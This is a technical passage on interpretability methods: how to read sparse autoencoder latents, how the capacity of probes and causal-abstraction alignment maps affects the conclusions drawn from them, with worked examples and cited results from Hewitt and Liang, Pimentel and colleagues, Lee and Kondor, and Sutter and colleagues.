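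Hedging can also mislead someone who audits a model with a single latent, because it changes the encoder as well as the decoder. A latent labelled "invoice fraud" might respond partly to ordinary accounting language that often appears alongside fraud. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar risk with a simplified mathematical model. If a complicated behaviour such as reasoning usually occurs with a simple cue such as the word "wait", a sparsity penalty favours the cue, because the behaviour is spread over many small components that each add to the penalty. A latent that appears to detect reasoning could therefore mostly be detecting "wait".

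An inactive latent is weak evidence that a concept is absent. In a TopK SAE, a fraud latent can become inactive because other latents score slightly higher, even if its own score hasn't changed. An auditor should therefore record the latent's score before the cutoff and test that score on labelled examples of fraud, paraphrases of them and unrelated text. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs use fixed thresholds after training, so other latents' scores don't affect whether a latent is active, but a weak activation can still fall below its threshold.

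The best number of active features can also depend on what they are used for. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) used SAEs to adjust causal estimates for differences between texts. It used a dictionary of 128 latents, with between 8 and 64 active. Having fewer active generally gave more accurate estimates and kept more of the data, but having more active gave confidence intervals that more often contained the true effect.

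## How powerful a probe may be

An auditor who finds no fraud latent in a dictionary can train a probe on labelled examples instead. A probe needs no dictionary, so width and active count no longer matter. The auditor still has to decide how flexible the probe may be. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. An MLP probe has hidden layers and can compute far more complicated functions of the same activations.

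### What a successful probe can show

Suppose a probe detects invoice fraud with 95% accuracy. The auditor might conclude that the activations contain information about fraud, that this information is easy to read out, or that the network uses it.

That the activations contain the information is the weakest claim, and for language models it is often true before anyone trains a probe. If *S* is a sentence, *T* is a property of it, and *R(S)* is the network's activations, then

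$$I(T;\,R(S)) \le I(T;\,S)$$

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Turning a sentence into activations cannot add information about *T*. If the sentence can be reconstructed from the activations, no information has been lost either, so the two sides are equal. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, conclude that we learn about the sentence and nothing about the network by searching for the most accurate possible probe.

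Whether information is easy to read out is a more interesting question. "Easy" means that a limited probe can do it, so a claim that information is easy to read out is incomplete until the researcher states the probe's limit.

A model may not use information that a probe can easily read out. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) described a series of turns in a room and the object visible after each one, then asked models what they would see after the last turn. Linear probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers of LLaMA2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the models answered 19% and 49% of the questions correctly, while people answered all of them correctly. MLP probes led to the same conclusions. The researchers traced the errors to attention heads in later layers that fail to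 connect the final viewpoint with the object seen there.

To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the network's output. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) added directions to activations to change a word's grammatical form, for example from past tense to an "-ing" form. In most models this flipped their own linear probe's prediction 98–100% of the time. They acknowledge that the experiment does not show what the model would have written.

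### Why capacity affects successes and failures differently

A linear probe is a special case of most larger probes. If a large probe fails despite having enough data, a linear probe would have failed too, so the large probe's failure rules out more ways the network could have encoded the property than a linear probe's failure would. Its success is less informative than a linear probe's, because the large probe may have computed the property rather than read it from the network.

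| | Linear probe | Large MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | A weighted sum of activations reveals the property | The activations contain enough to work out the property |
| Fails | The property may be encoded in a nonlinear way | The property is probably missing or badly blurred, if the probe had enough data |

A large probe can fit its training examples perfectly and still do worse than a small one on new examples. So a researcher who reports that even a large probe failed should show that the same probe can succeed at a comparable task.

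### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb and "run" an adjective. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

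$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

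The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so most of its extra capacity goes into memorising. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help. The rank-10 probe compresses each word's activations to ten numbers and predicts a label from them. Compared with the full linear probe, it loses only 0.2 points on the real task but 7.2 on the control task, so a probe can label parts of speech using very few of the dimensions it usually gets.

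Accuracy alone can be weak evidence of what a network has learned. An MLP probe reached 97.1% on a recurrent network with random weights, almost the same as on ELMo. The linear probe's accuracy was 0.6 points lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer and use word identity to predict the part of speech. If so, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy is poor evidence that it represents grammar better.

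Extra capacity helped more on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. After the researchers tuned the probes with selectivity in mind, an MLP with two hidden layers reached 92.8% accuracy, and a simpler bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words, reached 91.0%. The MLP was less selective (3.0 against 7.9). Hewitt and Liang think the simpler probe can't access some information about syntax, in which case a strict preference for selectivity would miss it.

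### What the control task measures besides the probe

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same probes on GPT-2 Small and on a copy with random weights. If accuracy on the control task depended only on the probe, it should have been about the same for both models.

| Method | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 |
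|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (linear) probe | 48.8% | 35.8% | 40.8 |
| MLP probe | 69.6% | 45.7% | 24.4 |
| Learned prompt | 74.5% | 7.7% | 19.8 |

It fell for all three methods. To memorise a label for "dog", a probe has to recognise "dog" in the activations, and the trained network makes this easier. The two checks disagree about the learned prompt, a set of trained vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself produces the label. The prompt has the lowest selectivity in the table, but it does far worse than the probes on the random network, which suggests that it learns the least by itself.

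The same effect appears within a single trained model. In Li and Subramani's tests of grammatical form in Llama-3-8B, the linear probe's selectivity rose from 0.04 at the first layer to 0.52 a quarter of the way through the network. Its accuracy on the real labels rose only from 91% to 97%, while its accuracy on random labels fell from 87% to 46%. The probe had the same capacity at both layers, so the change must come from the representation.

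Selectivity is still a sensible way to compare probes on one fixed set of activations. It is harder to interpret when the activations differ, because a higher score could mean that the activations encode grammar more clearly or only that they make words harder to recognise.

### Counting the bits in a probe

In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring description length instead. Imagine sending a list of labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender could transmit a probe, then whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. With *W* for the probe's weights, *h*<sub>i</sub> for the activations and *t*<sub>i</sub> for the labels, the cost in bits is roughly

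$$L = -\log_2 p(W) - \sum_i \log_2 p(t_i \mid h_i, W)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to make up for its errors and uncertainty. Suppose a small probe takes 5,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.8 bits of uncertainty per label, while a large one takes 30,000 and leaves 0.3. The small probe gives the shorter total with 10,000 labels (13,000 bits against 33,000), but the large one does with 100,000 (60,000 against 85,000). Description length therefore sets no fixed limit on capacity. A larger probe becomes worthwhile once there are enough labels for its lower uncertainty per label to offset its extra size.

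Pimentel and colleagues object that the first term depends on *p(W)*, which the researcher chooses in advance. That choice affects which probes take few bits to describe, so a researcher could pick one that favours the desired answer. Voita and Titov also offered a version that doesn't count the bits needed to describe the weights. It trains the probe on a small block of data, records how many bits are needed to encode the next block's labels using the probe's predictions, adds that block to the training data and repeats. A probe that finds a general rule early gets a lower total than one that memorises, because memorising doesn't help with new words. The researcher still chooses the type of probe and the size of the blocks.

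### The frontier between accuracy and complexity

Pimentel and colleagues prefer to keep a probe's accuracy and complexity separate, because judging by only one can give absurd answers. If only accuracy counts, any activations that preserve the sentence are as good as any others. If only simplicity counts, the best representation is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that identifies the word. Most words have a usual part of speech, and a very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, which a one-hot vector encodes directly. By this standard, one-hot vectors beat BERT, a trained language model, although they contain no information about context.

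For linear probes, one of their measures of complexity is the nuclear norm, the sum of the weight matrix's singular values σ<sub>i</sub>. These measure how strongly the matrix responds along each of its main directions. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \sum_j \sigma_j(W)$$

This is the same kind of size penalty as in an SAE. Varying λ gives probes of different complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Plotting the frontier for each representation shows which one allows the more accurate probe at each budget. To summarize a frontier in one number, Pimentel and colleagues measure the area beneath it. That area is unbounded unless they set a maximum complexity, so the measure also depends on a chosen budget.

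Even with the frontier, some comparisons gave implausible results. On simple labelling tasks, fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, seemed to encode more grammatical information than BERT. The researchers attribute this to the tasks, which a probe can mostly solve from the word alone. A better measure of complexity could not have fixed that. When the researchers instead asked for a complete grammatical analysis of each sentence, models that use context did much better than those that don't.

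### When a larger probe made no difference

Li and Subramani trained linear probes and small MLPs on 25 language models in six languages to predict either a word's grammatical form or its lexeme, the dictionary word behind it ("walk" for "walked"). For English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, the MLPs' selectivity was mostly lower than the linear probes' or about the same, so extra capacity rarely helped by this measure.

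Turkish was the exception, with the MLP more selective in several model families, especially for lexemes. This might reflect the complexity of Turkish words, but Turkish also had the smallest dataset. Each word form appeared 1.8 times on average, compared with 4.7 in English. With so few repetitions, a large probe has less chance to memorise random labels, which would raise its selectivity.

The lexeme probes had selectivity close to zero even where their accuracy was high, and Li and Subramani take this as a sign that the probes relied on surface correlations. But a word's form usually determines its lexeme, so the real task, like the control task, is largely a matter of memorising one label per word. We should therefore expect low selectivity even if a network represents lexemes well.

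In *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026), Yao, Polesello and colleagues tried to predict the central pressure of tropical cyclones from the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, on satellite images. Linear probes did much worse on intense storms (below 980 hectopascals), so the researchers used larger probes to check this failure. The table shows the average error of two larger probes, in standard deviations of pressure.

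| Probe on DINOv3 | Moderate storms | Intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with two layers | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Small transformer | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The transformer improved on the MLP for moderate storms but not for intense ones. A network trained from scratch on the images had an error of about 0.40 on intense storms, so the images contain at least some of the missing information. That figure uses a different standard deviation, so the comparison is rough. A linear probe on V-JEPA2, a model trained on video, had an error of 0.33, although it saw several frames instead of one. Changing the representation helped more than enlarging the probe, which supports the claim that DINOv3's activations blur the differences between intense storms, though no finite set of probes can prove that the information is absent.

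### A ladder of polynomial degrees

Most researchers choose between linear probes and MLPs by habit. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) try to derive the choice from two requirements.

They start from a symmetry in a network's final layer. The network turns its last hidden state *h* into a score for each possible output by multiplying it by a matrix Λ. If someone replaces *h* with *Bh*, for any invertible matrix *B*, and Λ with Λ*B*<sup>−1</sup>, every score stays the same:

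$$(\Lambda B^{-1})(Bh) = \Lambda h$$

Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, two final layers can produce identical scores only if their hidden states are related in this way. When the scores also include constant terms, the hidden states can also differ by a shift, so the general relation is affine, with *h* becoming *Bh* + *c*. Because the two versions behave identically, Lee and Kondor require that a family of probes that can compute a function in one version can also compute it in the other.

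They also require the probes to form a finite-dimensional linear space, which means that every probe in the family can be built by scaling and adding functions from one fixed, finite list.

Together, these requirements rule out most functions, even for probes that read a single number *x*. A family that contains max(0, *x*), the usual building block of an MLP, must also contain max(0, *x* − *b*) for every shift *b*, and no finite list of functions can generate all of these. A family that contains sin(*x*) can handle shifts with just sin(*x*) and cos(*x*), but stretching *x* produces sin(2*x*), sin(3*x*) and endlessly many others. Powers of *x* avoid both problems. For example, shifting *x*² gives *x*² + 2*bx* + *b*², which needs only *x*², *x* and a constant. Lee and Kondor prove that every family that meets the requirements, apart from the one containing only zero, consists of all polynomials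 up to some degree ℓ.

Capacity then becomes a whole number, with linear probes at degree 1. A polynomial probe of degree ℓ that reads *n* activations has

$$\binom{n+\ell}{\ell}$$

weights. For the 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, this comes to 769 weights at degree 1, 296,065 at degree 2 and about 76 million at degree 3. These steps are too large for most datasets, so Lee and Kondor also use a restricted probe of degree 2, which multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear term:

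$$f(x) = (\langle v_1, x\rangle + b_1)(\langle v_2, x\rangle + b_2) + \langle u, x\rangle + c$$

They call this a rank-1 probe. Probes of higher rank add more such products, so rank is a second limit within each degree.

### What a quadratic probe adds

The simplest task that needs a degree-2 probe is checking whether two values match. If *a* and *b* are each +1 or −1, their product is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* can separate the two cases. In Lee and Kondor's artificial data, linear probes stayed at 50% accuracy on this task and quadratic probes reached 100%.

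They then probed three Pythia language models for whether a subject and a verb agree in number. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied them to both words and gave the resulting 60 scores to a final probe. The table gives the chance that this probe ranks a matching pair above a mismatched one.

| Final probe | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
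| Full quadratic | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Rank-1 quadratic | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 probe beat the linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The full quadratic probe can represent everything the rank-1 probe can, but it has 1,891 weights instead of about 180. It fitted the training data almost perfectly but did worse on new pairs.

This gain is weak evidence about how Pythia handles agreement. The researchers defined the target as a match between two properties, so predicting it required a product. Pythia's activations supplied the grammatical number of the subject and the verb, and the probe compared them. Probes that worked directly from the activations of both words, without the 30 intermediate scores, did 20 to 32 points worse than the rank-1 probe. The experiment shows that the activations contain both properties, but not whether the network ever combines them.

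Changing the labels can sometimes make a higher-degree probe unnecessary. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers probed a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". A piece is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or yours and I am playing white. Colour is therefore a product of ownership and whose turn it is. A quadratic probe might have recovered colour by multiplying the two, and a researcher could then have concluded that the network represents colour nonlinearly, even though a linear probe with better labels gives a simpler account.

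### Do the requirements hold?

Lee and Kondor prove their symmetry only for the final layer, while most interpretability researchers study earlier ones. Inside an MLP block, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a researcher can't mix the neurons arbitrarily and still have a network of the same design. Lee and Kondor accept that other layers may have other symmetries, which would allow other probes. Lee, Canby and colleagues similarly warn that the proofs in earlier theories of linear representation cover only the last layer.

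The demand for a linear space is also open to question. An MLP probe with ten hidden units satisfies the symmetry requirement, because its first layer can absorb any affine change:

$$W(Bx + c) + b = (WB)x + (Wc + b)$$

An MLP with ten hidden units also has a finite number of weights. The theorem excludes it only because the sum of two such MLPs can need 20 hidden units. But the sum of two rank-1 quadratic probes can need rank 2, so the probes that did best in Lee and Kondor's experiment do not form a linear space either. Those probes do all lie within a finite-dimensional linear space, the space of all quadratic polynomials, while no finite-dimensional space contains every MLP with ten hidden units. This difference makes polynomials easier to analyse, but it gives little reason to distrust a small MLP.

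Training can also break the symmetry. Suppose a change of coordinates shrinks one activation to a hundredth of its size. A linear probe can compensate with a weight 100 times larger, but a penalty on squared weights is then 10,000 times larger for that weight. Li and Subramani's linear probe has such a penalty, and the nuclear norm also changes with the coordinates. The rank of a probe's weight matrix stays the same, which is an argument for limiting capacity by rank, as Hewitt and Liang did.

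### How many inputs a probe may read

A researcher can also limit how many activations a probe sees. A *k*-sparse probe is a linear probe that may give a non-zero weight to at most *k* of them:

$$\hat{y} = \text{sigmoid}\Big(b + \sum_{j \in J} w_j x_j\Big), \qquad |J| \le k$$

The sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues used such probes to look for more than 100 features among the neurons of seven language models. In early layers, they found many features that were each spread over a small combination of neurons. In middle layers, dedicated neurons seemed to represent some features of the wider context, such as the language of a text.

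A claim that one neuron represents a concept usually rests on a good score from a probe limited to one neuron (*k* = 1). Suppose half the texts in a dataset are French. In one case, nine neurons with independent noise each average two standard deviations higher on French text. In the other, a single neuron averages six standard deviations higher.

| Neurons the probe may read | Nine equal neurons | One reliable neuron |
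|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

At *k* = 1, a researcher could report a French neuron with 84% accuracy in the first network, although eight others are just as good, so the choice is arbitrary. At *k* = 9, the two networks look identical. Even the reliable neuron might have copies, which the probe could omit without losing accuracy. To find them, the researcher could remove the chosen neuron from the data and train the probe again.

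The best single neuron may also drop out of the best probe as *k* grows. Suppose neuron A detects French with 84% accuracy. Neuron B carries a clean French signal plus heavy noise, and neuron C carries only the same noise. Neither B nor C is much use alone, but B minus C is the clean signal. The best probe therefore reads A when *k* = 1 but B and C when *k* = 2. Ranking neurons individually and keeping the top two could miss this pair.

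Even a probe with *k* = 1 can score well by chance, because its neuron is chosen as the best of many. One MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons. If each were on or off at random, about three would match the labels of ten examples perfectly. At *k* = 2, there are 4.7 million pairs to choose from. The researcher therefore needs to choose the neurons on one set of examples and measure accuracy on another.

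A count of inputs also depends on the coordinates. Lee and Kondor point out that a sparse polynomial usually becomes dense in new coordinates that mix the activations, and the same is true of a sparse linear probe. They trained a probe on the 50 most useful terms of a quadratic polynomial, then changed the coordinates but kept the same 50 positions. The probe's predictions became far worse than always guessing the average. Counting inputs makes most sense where the network treats each one separately, as it does with neurons, and less sense in the residual stream.

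Setting *k* = 1 means something different for SAE latents than for neurons, because neurons are part of the network, while latents are coordinates the researcher supplies. A single latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B is the output of a trained encoder that can use all 2,304 numbers in the residual stream. A probe on one latent can therefore draw on far more of the network's activity than *k* = 1 suggests, and the encoder's training on a large amount of text has already shaped the probe's input.

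Feature splitting and absorption affect how such a probe improves with *k*. If a "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", a probe that uses only that latent misses the word, but adding the latent for "short" can fix this. Each further latent may cover one more missed word. The number of latents a probe needs can therefore depend on the dictionary rather than the model, as it did when Bussmann and colleagues compared ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs.

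Sparse probes on SAE latents have had mixed success as practical detectors. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with ordinary probes in difficult conditions such as few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. They won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. An auditor who only wants to detect fraud may therefore do as well with a linear probe on the raw activations. An auditor who wants to know which latents carry the information should report accuracy at several values of *k*, along with the latents chosen at each.

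## How flexible the map from network to algorithm may be

A probe can recover a variable that the network never uses. Causal abstraction is a harder test. A researcher uses an alignment map to edit a proposed algorithm's variables inside the network, then checks the effect on the network's output. The researcher has to decide how flexible the map may be, as with a probe.

### Swapping one variable between two inputs

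In a common test case, hierarchical equality, a network sees four objects and has to compute

$$y = \big((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big)$$

The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm works out whether each pair matches, stores the two results and then compares them.

An interchange intervention tests this algorithm by copying one variable from a source input into a run on a base input. Suppose the base is A, A, B, C and the source is D, E, F, F. Exactly one pair matches in each, so the algorithm answers no to both. Copying the source's result for the first pair ("different") into the base run gives the algorithm two pairs that differ, so its answer becomes yes. The network passes if it also switches to yes when the researcher copies the corresponding part of its hidden state (a layer's activations on one input).

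If φ is the alignment map, *h* a hidden state and *S* the set of coordinates assigned to the variable, the edited state is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}(z'), \qquad z'_i = \begin{cases}\phi(h_{\text{source}})_i & i \in S\\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The network then continues from *h′*. The map must be invertible so that the researcher can turn the edited coordinates back into activations. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

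The simplest maps leave the hidden state as it is and assign each variable its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which first rotates the hidden state and then assigns each variable *k* of the new coordinates, which span a *k*-dimensional linear subspace. Gradient descent finds the rotation while the network's weights stay fixed. On one task, the method found a rotation with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The most flexible maps are arbitrary invertible functions.

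Even linear maps can have a large budget. In GPT-2 Small's residual stream, choosing one direction means setting 767 free numbers, and choosing a 384-dimensional subspace means setting 147,456. A subspace that covers the whole hidden state is useless here, because the swap replaces everything and the network gives the answer for the source input.

### Two readings of one layer

A two-bit example shows why the choice of maps matters. Suppose a network takes input bits *a* and *b* and outputs *a* xor *b*, which is 1 when the bits differ. Suppose also that one of its layers has a different hidden state for each of the four inputs.

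| Input (*a*, *b*) | Hidden state | First map reads (*a*, *b*) | Second map reads (*a* xor *b*, *b*) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | *h*₁ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | *h*₂ | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | *h*₃ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | *h*₄ | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Both maps are invertible. The first corresponds to an algorithm that stores the two bits and compares them later, and the second to one that has already compared them and only has to pass on the result.

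Take (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Under the first map, copying *a* gives the reading (1, 0), which is state *h*₃, and the network outputs 1, as the first algorithm predicts. Under the second map, copying *a* xor *b* changes nothing, because its value is 0 for both inputs. The network outputs 0, as the second algorithm predicts. Every other swap also succeeds, so both maps have an IIA of 100%. One researcher could therefore report that this layer has already computed the exclusive-or, and another that it has not.

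Allowing only linear maps can decide between the two accounts. If the four states are the corners of a square, with *a* along one side and *b* along the other, no linear map can read *a* xor *b*, which rules out the second account. If the sides are instead *a* xor *b* and *b*, no linear map can read *a*, which rules out the first.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, use the same pair of labellings to study which changes of coordinates are harmless. Setting *a* to 0 overwrites one number with a constant under the first labelling, but under the second it requires copying the current value of *b* into the slot for *a* xor *b*. This does not favour the first labelling, because setting *a* xor *b* to 0 is just as awkward under that one.

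They prove that a change of coordinates is guaranteed to preserve every account built on given blocks of coordinates only if it rearranges values within each block, apart from moving coordinates to new positions. The rearrangement within a block can be arbitrarily nonlinear, but an account may not survive a change that mixes blocks standing for different variables. The theorem takes the blocks as given, so it doesn't settle the two-bit case, where the dispute is over which blocks to choose.

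### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

The problem extends beyond small examples. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under five assumptions that if the map can be any invertible function at each layer, a network that solves a task aligns perfectly with every algorithm for that task.

| Assumption | Meaning | How plausible it is |
|---|---|---|
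| Countable inputs | The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends | True of text and digital images, but not of arbitrary real numbers |
| No collisions | Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer | Probably close to true in practice |
| Reachable outputs | At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output | Can fail for a few tokens in language models, but this seems rare |
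| Enough room | The network has a neuron for each variable, in a suitable order, and a spare one in every layer | Easy to satisfy with a large network and a simple algorithm |
| Correct network | The network gives the right answer on every input | Often false of real language models |

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers with random initial weights almost surely avoid collisions. They also find no collisions among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that some operations inside a transformer, such as normalisation, can give the same result for different activations. It still treats language models as invertible on the inputs they actually receive.

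The proof constructs a map that computes the algorithm's answers itself. For example, if a layer has two coordinates and the inputs are numbered, the map turns the hidden state for input 5 into (5, 5) and the one for input 8 into (8, 8), so either coordinate alone identifies the input. With input 5 as the base and input 8 as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (8, 5), which no input produces. This pair identifies both the base and the source, and therefore determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap. The inverse map sends (8, 5) to an unused hidden state from which the network gives that answer.

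There are always enough unused states. The third assumption supplies one state for each answer, and because networks are continuous, all the states very close to it lead to the same answer. Each answer therefore has uncountably many states, while the swaps can produce only countably many combinations. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer, using the spare neurons to carry forward the values of earlier variables.

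The construction does not depend on how the network computes its answers. The map is in effect a lookup table, and the rest of the network only has to turn a suitable state into the required output.

### From a perfect map in theory to a trained one

A proof that such a map exists does not guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained increasingly flexible maps, from assignments of neurons to rotations to reversible neural networks with up to ten layers. They measured IIA on swaps held out from training.

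The first network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and solved hierarchical equality with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of the algorithm that stores both comparisons fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher could conclude that the network holds the two comparisons in its early layers and has combined them by the third. With a ten-layer reversible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed the evidence for that conclusion. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

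One algorithm, which copied the first object and did all the comparing at the end, did not fit: its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The reversible map could fit this algorithm with over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training swaps, but it got no higher than 55% on a training set of 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map lacked the capacity. In the third layer, the closest pair of states with the same results on both comparisons was about 45 times closer together than the closest pair that differed on at least one. Among the raw inputs, it was only about twice as close. The network had kept the first object's identity, but recovering it required very fine distinctions. A map described only as "nonlinear" therefore still has a limited budget, and that limit can affect which algorithms appear to fit.

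The most troubling result comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. If *p*, *q* and *r* each stand for whether a pair of objects matches, then

$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r) = q \wedge (p \vee r)$$

A network can use either of two algorithms. The first computes the two brackets on the left and joins them with "or". The second computes *q* and the bracket on the right and joins them with "and". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's variables there. They then tested both algorithms on both networks.

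| Network trained to use | Map | IIA, left-hand algorithm | IIA, right-hand algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand algorithm | Linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| Left-hand algorithm | Reversible network | about 100% | about 100% |
| Right-hand algorithm | Linear | about 65% | about 100% |
| Right-hand algorithm | Reversible network | about 100% | about 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm and flexible maps could not, but the training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons, where a linear map could easily find it. The experiment therefore shows only that linear maps work when the encoding is linear.

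### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues ran a similar test on name completion, using four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. For example, after "Juana and Kristi found a mango", the correct completion of "Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". If a swap changes the variable, the answer should change to "Kristi".

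With a flexible map, IIA reached 100% on untrained models of all four sizes, although their random weights contain no learned information about names or giving. The two smallest models never learned the task, even with full training. The algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less accurately than with their untrained versions.

This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the network is correct, because the proof needs that assumption only for runs without a swap. In those runs, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its own answer. IIA measures runs with a swap, in which the inverse map determines the state that the rest of the network receives. Training the map can add an ability that the original model lacked, like the pruning that found a circuit for a nonsense task.

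The researchers also followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000. A reversible map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Training apparently put the information into a form that simpler maps could use, which the eight-layer map alone would not have shown.

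### Allowing only linear maps

The usual response is to go back to linear maps. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode the relevant variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model encoded a causal variable nonlinearly. But they describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences by storing each symbol as a vector's direction and its position in the sequence as the vector's length. A researcher who allowed only linear maps could miss such a code, so finding only linear codes would be weak evidence that networks encode everything linearly.

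*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges that alignment maps are not unique. Its definition of a representation allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so a map cannot amplify a weak signal into a strong one.

An advantage of linear maps is that they can fail to find a variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used them to look for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic. In two versions of a model, swapping the best subspace produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. The scores were similarly low on the problems used to choose the subspace (3.1% and 9.4%), so overfitting does not explain the failure. The models may still represent the carry, either nonlinearly or somewhere the search did not cover.

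Linear maps can also do some of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues sometimes measured an IIA with a linear map that was higher than the network's accuracy without intervention.

### Accuracy at several levels of flexibility

Reporting IIA for several kinds of map avoids choosing one, much as an accuracy–complexity frontier does for probes. For the 410-million-parameter model, these results would show that only the untrained version needs a deep map. Sutter and colleagues find this difference intuitively persuasive as evidence for linear encoding, but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. They know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy should justify a more complex map.

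The curve also depends on how well each map trains. For an untrained Pythia model, the map's training loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly dropped. A researcher who stopped training at step 5,000 would have reported that no alignment existed. The researchers found no good alignment in one of five retrained copies of the 410-million-parameter model, although that copy had learned the task. They suspect they trained the map poorly.

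### An untrained network as a control

Another safeguard is to train the same kind of map on the same network with random weights. If the map also scores 100% there, the same score on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. On the original name-completion test, flexible maps fail this check and linear maps do better.

However, subtracting the untrained model's score from the trained model's would be a mistake. For the two smallest Pythia models, the result would be negative, because the untrained versions aligned better. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training these models compress their hidden states into a few directions, which makes the states harder for a map to tell apart. The control shows what a map can do without a trained network, but it doesn't measure how much the map contributes to a trained network's score.

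### Testing the map on new inputs

Because the map in the proof is a lookup table, a natural test is whether a map works on new inputs. The trained maps passed the ordinary version of this test, since every IIA reported for the Pythia models was measured on sentences the map had not seen. But the training and test sentences used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, flexible maps still aligned perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well.

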